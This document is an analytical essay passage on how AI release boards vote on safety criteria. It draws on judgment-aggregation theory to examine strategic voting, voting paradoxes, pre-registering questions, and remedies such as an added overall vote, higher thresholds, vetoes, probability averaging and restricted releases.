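Under the gate rule, an extra no vote can block a release but can never cause one. An objector who cares only about stopping the model therefore loses nothing by voting no on every criterion, however the others vote. This means secret ballots do little to prevent dishonest votes, and they may lead to more of them. If the board votes openly on one criterion at a time, an objector who dislikes lying can answer honestly until the last one and lie only if the others have passed. In a secret ballot on all three at once, the same person has to lie in case the others pass.

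Members who want the release have less room to vote strategically. Under the all-criteria standard, they already pass the model on every criterion, and as long as they are a majority, the objectors can't outvote them on any. But if some supporters are willing to forgive a failure, they may have a reason to vote falsely. For example, a supporter who thinks the model fails on cyber misuse might vote yes on that criterion because an honest vote could help the objectors block the release.

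### When honest voting is safe

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a vote from the incentive to do so. A member has an opportunity if the group's finding on some statement differs from the member's own view and the member could make the two match by misreporting a judgment. Whether the member also has an incentive depends on what the member wants.

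They prove that a rule gives nobody an opportunity to vote strategically exactly when it meets two conditions. The group's finding on each statement must depend only on members' judgments of that statement, and more support for a statement must never cause the group to reject it. The overall vote meets both conditions. The gate rule meets them for each criterion but not for the release decision, which depends on votes about biological misuse.

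Suppose a board must reach complete and consistent findings on the criteria and the release, whatever its members believe, and each finding must be able to go either way depending on the votes. Then the only voting rule that leaves no opportunity for manipulation is a dictatorship, in which one member decides every finding.

Whether this matters in practice depends on members' aims, and Dietrich and List compare two kinds.

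| What members care about | Criterion-first procedure | Overall-vote procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Getting each criterion right, in their own view | no reason to lie | no reason to lie |
| Getting the release decision right, in their own view | objectors may gain by lying | no reason to lie |

"Reason-oriented" members care about the board's finding on each criterion, not about whether the model is released. They have no reason to vote falsely, because a false vote can only move the finding on that criterion away from what they believe. "Outcome-oriented" members care about the release decision. If all members are outcome-oriented, voting criterion by criterion leads to the same decision as an overall vote. Objectors can fail the model on every criterion without risking the outcome they want, and supporters can likewise pass it on every criterion, so each criterion gets the same tally as an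 overall vote would.

*Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) restates a 1991 result by Barberà and colleagues. Voting question by question, with a fixed number of votes needed for each, gives nobody a reason to lie if preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one question does not depend on the results of the others. Member 1's preferences are not separable, because Member 1 wants the biological safeguards criterion to fail only because the other two are going to pass.

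Members can also manipulate the result when they give numerical estimates instead of yes-or-no votes. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that a member can shift an average by exaggerating. If five members put a risk at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 4%, the average is 2.4%, within a 3% limit. If the last member reports 10% instead, the average rises to 3.6%, above the limit. The median, the middle estimate, is 2% in both cases. But when a board estimates several connected quantities, the medians may contradict one another. If the board calculates one quantity from the others to avoid this, members can manipulate the result again.

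No published evidence shows whether members of a release board would vote on each finding for its own sake or to get the outcome they want. Members have reasons to care about the findings themselves, since a board's view of a biological filter may guide how the developer protects its next model. Justice Kennedy went further in *Fulminante* by accepting his colleagues' finding and voting against the result he thought correct. But a member who believes a release could kill many people will find it hard to be indifferent to the outcome.

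Members may also vote against their honest judgments even when they all want the same thing. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) studies groups that agree on the right decision in every situation but have imperfect evidence about which situation they are in. A member might vote no on a safeguard they think is probably adequate because a false approval would be much worse than a false rejection. A member might also reason that their vote matters only when the others are evenly split, and treat that split as further evidence.

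For such groups, voting on the criteria can always do at least as well as voting on the outcome, and sometimes better. The proof shows that members can reproduce the outcome vote when they vote on the criteria. Everyone who would have voted for release passes the model on every criterion, everyone else fails it on every criterion, and nobody can improve the result by voting differently. The guarantee therefore holds even when the ballots contain no information about the separate risks. It also applies only to the best pattern of votes the group could settle on, and the group may settle on a worse one.

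### What false votes cost

In the five-by-three table, a false vote gives the majority the decision it wants. If all five members care only about the outcome and apply the all-criteria standard, the board also has the same error rates as an overall vote, which produces fewer false approvals but many more false rejections.

False votes also make the board's record inaccurate. After member 1's false vote, the minutes show that the board found the biological safeguards inadequate and the other two sets adequate. The engineers would then work on the one set that member 1 has no complaint about. If all three objectors vote no on everything, the minutes show a majority against every set of safeguards, although a majority thinks each set is adequate. Later boards could not rely on those findings, and the developer could not use the votes to learn which members judge a given risk well.

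A board that wants the majority's overall verdict to prevail can ask members to vote directly on whether to approve the model. If it relies on strategic voting instead, it will reach the same decision only if enough objectors are willing to lie about their views on the criteria, and the recorded reasons for the decision will then be false.

### Who controls the list, and when

Developers write their own safety frameworks, so those who want to launch a model usually also decide how to divide its risks into criteria. The board's chair or the staff who prepare the meeting may choose the exact questions the board votes on. They have the most power after an informal discussion has revealed who objects to what, because they can then work out the result under each wording.

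The right to call another vote also gives members some control over the result. After the criteria pass, an opponent could propose a vote on the findings as a package, and Baharav and colleagues describe how this can expose general dissatisfaction with a result that seemed perfectly democratic. They find it somewhat reassuring that, when there are many issues, it is computationally hard to find a package that beats the one the majority chose issue by issue. But three criteria allow only eight packages, so any member of a release board could check them by hand.

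Even changing the wording from positive to negative may matter. In Bonnefon's framing experiments, this change could reverse which procedure participants preferred, with large swings in the verdicts they endorsed.

As a precaution, a board can fix its questions before the evaluation results arrive. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the categories of harm and the decision criteria before any deployment decision, to prevent later reframing and create a public record. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers to state before testing which results would raise their assessment of the risk, but allows later changes if the developer acknowledges them. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), such registration is "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, where the choice of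 scoring method alone can create or reverse an apparent finding.

A developer would have to commit to the exact questions its release board votes on and to the rule for combining the answers. Registering only the topics would not be enough, because "biological misuse, cyber misuse and misalignment" could be put to the board as one, two or three votes.

Settling the list of questions early would stop a drafter from fitting them to known objections, but would be less effective against a drafter who can predict the objections. If the board consists of specialists who tend to find problems in their own fields, asking one question per field favors approval, and the developer knows this before any test has run. Someone without a stake in the launch should therefore approve the list. Settling it early also doesn't discourage strategic votes.

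Some changes will still be necessary, because tests can reveal dangers that nobody listed. If members don't change their other votes, adding a criterion while keeping the old ones can only make the gate rule stricter, so a developer can't use it to get a model approved. Splitting or rewording a criterion late deserves more suspicion, because either can turn a refusal into an approval.

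## Voting rules that prevent or reveal the conflict

Even with a fair list of criteria and honest votes, the gate rule can release a model that most members would reject. A board that wants to avoid this has to count votes differently, and every way of doing so has a drawback. List and Pettit's impossibility theorem, described earlier, shows that no rule for counting yes-or-no votes on the criteria and the release can have all five of the properties below.

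| Property | What it means on a release board | Remedies that give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Any opinions | The rule works whatever members think, as long as each member's own answers are complete and consistent | publishing votes and discussing them again |
| Equal members | Swapping two members' ballots changes nothing | a specialist's veto |
| Equal questions | Each finding depends only on the votes on that question, and the same rule applies to every question | a veto for any member; compromises |
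| Complete findings | The board answers every question | supermajorities that can leave a question open |
| Consistent findings | The answers do not contradict one another | an overall vote alongside the criterion votes |

With an odd number of members, majority voting on every question has every property except the last. The five-by-three board, for example, would find each set of safeguards adequate but vote 3–2 against release, which contradicts a policy of releasing any model that passes every criterion.

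The gate rule avoids the contradiction by treating the questions unequally. The remedies below either drop a different condition or treat the questions even less equally. The table omits averaging probabilities because the theorem covers only yes-or-no answers.

### A binding overall vote

The simplest change is to add an overall vote on release after the criterion votes, and to release the model only if it passes every criterion and wins the overall vote. The board with five members and three criteria would then reject the model 3–2.

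If every member holds the all-criteria standard, the overall vote alone decides whether the model is approved. As explained earlier, a majority for release then guarantees a majority on every criterion, so the criterion votes can never block a model that has won the overall vote. Their only use is to show the engineers where members see problems.

The criterion votes do add protection when members are more forgiving. Suppose all five members think the misalignment safeguards are inadequate but vote for release because the model passes the other two criteria. The model wins the overall vote 5–0, and only the 5–0 vote against it on misalignment blocks its release. With the forgiving members in the earlier calculation, an overall vote alone approved 19% of models with one failing criterion. Also requiring the model to pass every criterion would cut that to 5.1% or less.

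The drawback is that the minutes show the board finding every safeguard adequate but refusing the model anyway. A developer can remove this contradiction by changing its policy so that passing every criterion is necessary for release but not sufficient. Majority voting then gives consistent findings, as Grandi's result implies, because each remaining rule links only two questions. Members who vote against a model should have to give their reasons, so that the engineers know what else the board wants.

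The policy also has to state that the criterion findings do not bind the overall vote. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) shows that when a group takes questions one at a time and earlier answers constrain later ones, the order can decide the result. If the five-by-three board voted on the criteria first, its findings would commit it to release. If it voted on release first, it would refuse, and to stay consistent it would then have to fail the model on whichever criterion came last. The minutes would list that criterion as the reason for refusal only because of its place on the agenda.

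### Higher thresholds for each criterion

A board can also keep the gate rule but require more than a bare majority on each criterion. Requiring three quarters of the votes rules out Anscombe's paradox. On a board of five, that means four votes, so the five-by-three model fails because it gets only three on each criterion.

The same threshold does not exclude the doctrinal paradox. In the earlier table of five specialists, each criterion passed 4–1 and every member rejected the model. To rule out such cases, the board has to limit the total number of fails. If a criterion needs *q* votes to pass on a board of *n*, it can pass with up to *n* − *q* fails, and each could come from a different member. With *k* criteria, the conflict is impossible only if *k* × (*n* − *q*) is smaller than the smallest majority of the board. Dietrich and List's general condition for consistent findings requires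 the same when a simple majority is enough to refuse a release. This limit gives the following thresholds.

| Members | Votes needed with two criteria | With three criteria | With five criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 11 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

With three criteria, a board of five needs unanimity and a board of nine needs eight votes. These are the smallest whole numbers of votes that reach the share 1 − 1/(2*k*) from the section on likelihood.

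The criteria can have different thresholds. A board of five with three criteria avoids the conflict as long as its thresholds allow at most two fail votes in total. It could require unanimity on biological and cyber misuse and accept a 3–2 vote on misalignment, or require unanimity on one criterion and four votes on each of the others. A developer could set the highest thresholds for the risks it considers most serious.

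High thresholds block many good models. If each member judges each criterion correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, a five-member board that requires four votes on each criterion approves only 0.4% of models that fail one criterion. But it also rejects 60% of models that pass all three. Requiring unanimity raises that figure to 96.5%, while an overall vote rejects about 48%.

The board must also decide how to record a 3–2 vote in favor when a pass requires four votes. It can leave the criterion undecided, which gives up completeness, or record a fail, which makes a criterion easier to fail than to pass. The choice matters little for release, since the model stays unreleased either way, but the engineers should know whether most members doubted the safeguard or only two did.

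If a board of five with three criteria required four votes for every finding, including a refusal, it would never contradict itself, but its findings could still imply releasing a model that most members would reject. For example, if three members each failed the model on a different criterion, every criterion would pass 4–1, while the refusal would get only three votes.

### Vetoes

Requiring unanimity to pass each criterion gives every member a veto. By Dietrich and List's conditions, unanimity is also the only threshold rule that always produces complete and consistent findings on two or more necessary criteria and the release. Passing a criterion and approving the release must each take every vote, and a single vote must be enough for the opposite finding.

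List (2011), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, suggests that groups with a strong culture of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, may adopt demanding thresholds and accept the risk of stalemate. A release board may find that risk harder to accept, since one mistaken or stubborn member could block every model. A milder rule would let one member suspend a release for a fixed period while the developer runs the tests that member asks for. This would help prevent hasty releases, but a majority could still ignore the test results.

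Alternatively, the board could keep the ordinary majority vote but let only the specialist on each criterion veto the model on that criterion. This would have stopped the model that five specialists each failed in their own field. Whether it stops the five-by-three model depends on who the specialists are. If members 1, 2 and 3 are the specialists on biological misuse, cyber misuse and misalignment, each passes the model in their own field, so nobody uses the veto. The model still gets through in 13 of the 60 ways to assign a different member to each criterion as its specialist.

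A specialist veto can even leave in place an approval that nobody supports.

| | Biological | Cyber | Misalignment | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologist | **pass** | fail | pass | reject |
| Security expert | pass | **pass** | fail | reject |
| Alignment researcher | fail | pass | **pass** | reject |
| **Board** | **passes 2–1** | **passes 2–1** | **passes 2–1** | **rejects 3–0** |

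Bold entries in the members' rows mark each specialist's own field. On each criterion, a majority that includes the specialist approves the model, but all three members would reject it overall.

Giving specialists the final say in their own fields, which is a stronger power than a veto, can produce a conclusion that every member rejects. In an example from *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007), half of a committee are experts on whether carbon emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. Each half says yes in its own field and no in the other. If the committee follows its experts, it has to conclude that warming is coming, which every member denies. Dietrich and List prove that when questions are connected in this way, no consistent rule that allows for every combination of opinions can give each of two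 or more members the final say on a question of their own and also respect every unanimous judgment.

The practical answer for a release board is to let a unanimous vote against release override the specialists or, more simply, to add an overall vote. List and Pettit also mention giving one person authority only when the votes conflict, with a right of appeal if enough members object. A chair with this power would decide only when a model passes the criteria but fails the overall vote, which is a much narrower power than that of the chair of OpenAI's advisory group.

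### Averaging probabilities

Yes-or-no votes don't record how sure members are. Members could instead estimate the chance that each set of safeguards suffices and the chance that all of them do, and the board could average the estimates.

List explains that averaging members' probabilities avoids the theorem's conclusion. If each member's probabilities obey the laws of probability, so do the averages. The method also works for any combination of opinions and can treat all members and all questions alike.

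Suppose a member who passes a safeguard in the five-by-three table thinks it has a 90% chance of being sufficient, and a member who fails it thinks the chance is 40%. Suppose also that members treat the three safeguards as independent. Members 1, 2 and 3 then each estimate the chance that all three are sufficient at 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 14.4%, while members 4 and 5 estimate it at 72.9%. The average is 37.8%, so a board that required 90% confidence would reject the model.

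The board must base its decision on that combined estimate. The average for each criterion is 70%, so if a criterion passed whenever its average was above 50%, all three would pass, even though the board's own estimate makes it more likely than not that some safeguard is inadequate. The board also can't multiply the three averages, which would give 34.3% instead of 37.8%, because averaging does not preserve the independence that each member assumed. It is better to ask members directly for the chance that all three safeguards are adequate.

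Averaging can still approve a model that most members would reject. If three members put the combined chance at 88% and two put it at 99%, the average is 92.4%. A board with a 90% limit would release the model, although three members think it falls short. This is less worrying than the five-by-three case because the three members' estimates are only slightly below the limit. A board can prevent this by using the median instead, which here is 88%. With an odd number of members, comparing the median with the limit gives the same result as an overall vote in which everyone applies that limit.

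A board may want to give specialists more weight, but averages are sure to be coherent only if each member's weight stays the same across questions. Suppose the board adopts its biologist's estimate of 20% that the biological safeguards suffice, but averages everyone's estimates that all the safeguards suffice and gets 50%. It would then be treating all the safeguards as more likely to suffice than the biological ones alone. *Respect for experts or respect for unanimity?* (2014) proves that the conflict between expert rights and unanimity also arises for pooled probabilities. A board can avoid it by excluding combinations of opinions in which the experts' rights could conflict, or by using questions that do not all depend on one another.

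The method requires more precise judgments from members than a vote does. Someone who can say that a filter is good enough may have no basis for choosing between 85% and 95%. A member can also move an average by exaggerating, as explained in the section on strategic voting.

### Publishing each member's votes

A board may not want to change its voting rule before it knows whether the conflict ever happens. It can find out by recording each member's votes on all the criteria in a single row, as in the tables here, and showing the rows to whoever makes the final decision.

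Vote totals alone are not enough to reveal the conflict, because they do not show which fail votes came from the same member. Recording each member's vote on every criterion is practical, since the FDA transcript of the Medtronic meeting lists each panel member's three votes by name.

The rows affect the release only if a rule uses them. For example, a rule could require the board to discuss the model again before release if every criterion passes but most members failed the model on at least one. In the five-by-three case, members 1, 2 and 3 would learn that they are a majority against the model, though for different reasons. If member 2 persuades member 1 that the biological safeguards are weak, that criterion fails and the gate rule blocks the release. If the discussion satisfies member 1 about both cyber misuse and misalignment, three members support release, and both ways of counting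 favor it.

List and Pettit treat this kind of convergence as a way around their theorem, and they describe one sufficient pattern of opinion. In this pattern, the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is in every majority, so the board's findings match that person's answers and must be consistent. On the five-by-three board, a different pair of members fails the model on each criterion, and each pair would have to stand together at one end of the line. The line has only two ends for the three pairs, so the board cannot be lined up this way.

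A second discussion may not produce the pattern. List and Pettit are cautious about whether deliberation brings people together, and cite Sunstein's work on group polarization. The board therefore needs a rule for what happens if the conflict remains. If the criterion votes stand by default, members who want the release can wait out the discussion. If the release stays on hold until an overall vote approves it, they have to persuade enough of the other members to vote for it.

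Publication also puts pressure on members, who may each hesitate to be the only one on record against a profitable launch or in favor of a model that later does harm. Showing named rows to the decision-maker and anonymous ones to the public would reduce this pressure while still revealing the conflict.

### Releasing with restrictions

A board that disagrees about a full release may still agree on a limited one. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer prove that there is always a package of findings that agrees with the majority on more than half of the issues and has no more opponents than supporters. If the number of voters is odd, at least one such package has more supporters than opponents.

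In the five-by-three table, a package that passes the model on two criteria and fails it on the third wins 4–1. If the failed criterion is misalignment, members 1, 2, 4 and 5 each agree with two of the three findings. Only member 3, who trusts the misalignment safeguards and neither of the others, votes against the package. It matches eight of the 15 individual judgments, only one fewer than passing the model on all three criteria. *The Price of Majority Support* shows that with three issues, some package with majority support always matches at least five sixths as many judgments as the best possible package.

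This compromise is poor as a set of findings. Three of the five members think the misalignment safeguards suffice, but the board would record the opposite to win votes. Failing either of the other criteria instead would also win 4–1, so the votes don't justify singling out misalignment.

It makes more sense as a compromise about what to do. The board could release the model without the tools that let it act on its own, so that weak misalignment safeguards matter less, or give only vetted security firms access to its cyber abilities. Suppose a restriction aimed at one criterion fully answers the doubts of members who failed the model on it, and nobody objects to restrictions they think unnecessary. Then restricting the model on misalignment alone wins 4–1 under the most-criteria standard, as above.

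However, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer's guarantee uses that lenient standard. Under the all-criteria standard, the same restricted release loses 3–2, because members 1, 2 and 3 each still consider another safeguard inadequate. Restrictions on two criteria are enough for a majority if they cover cyber misuse and misalignment, because member 1 then has no remaining objection and joins members 4 and 5. Restricting biological misuse as well would satisfy all five members.

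A board with only a few criteria can easily check every possible package. Deciding whether a restriction removes a danger is much harder. The board has to judge that on evidence too, and if it votes on each restriction separately, the original problem can come back.

List also describes a more mechanical compromise, which chooses the consistent set of findings that differs from the fewest of the members' answers. In the five-by-three case, this produces a tie. The five members give 20 answers, counting release as a fourth question. Passing every criterion and releasing the model differs from nine of them, and so does passing any two criteria, failing the third and refusing the model. The board would need a tie-breaking rule, and a cautious one would be to refuse the model.

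### The remedies compared

The next table applies the main remedies to the five-by-three board and to the board of five specialists who each fail the model in their own field. It assumes the all-criteria standard, and its averages use the earlier estimates of 90% and 40%.

| Rule | Five-by-three board | Five specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Gate rule alone | releases | releases |
| Gate rule and overall vote | refuses, 3–2 | refuses, 5–0 |
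| Four votes of five on each criterion | refuses | releases |
| Veto for any member | refuses | refuses |
| Gate rule and specialist veto | depends on who the specialists are | refuses |
| Average chance that all safeguards suffice, with a 90% limit | refuses, at 38% | refuses, at 26% |
| Published votes | second discussion | second discussion |
| Release with restrictions | needs restrictions on two of three criteria | needs restrictions on three of five criteria |

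The overall vote handles both cases and is easy to add, so it is the natural first choice for a board whose members treat every criterion as necessary. Publishing the rows takes little extra work and shows the engineers which doubts led to a refusal. A four-vote threshold serves a different purpose. It stops the board from relying on a safeguard that two of its five members distrust, even when most members would release the model.

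These stricter rules refuse far fewer good models when members judge the safeguards more accurately. If each member's judgments were right 90% of the time instead of 80%, the four-vote threshold would refuse 22.5% of good models instead of 60%, and the overall vote would refuse about 13% instead of 48%. A developer that invests in better tests can therefore use a more cautious voting rule without refusing as many good models.
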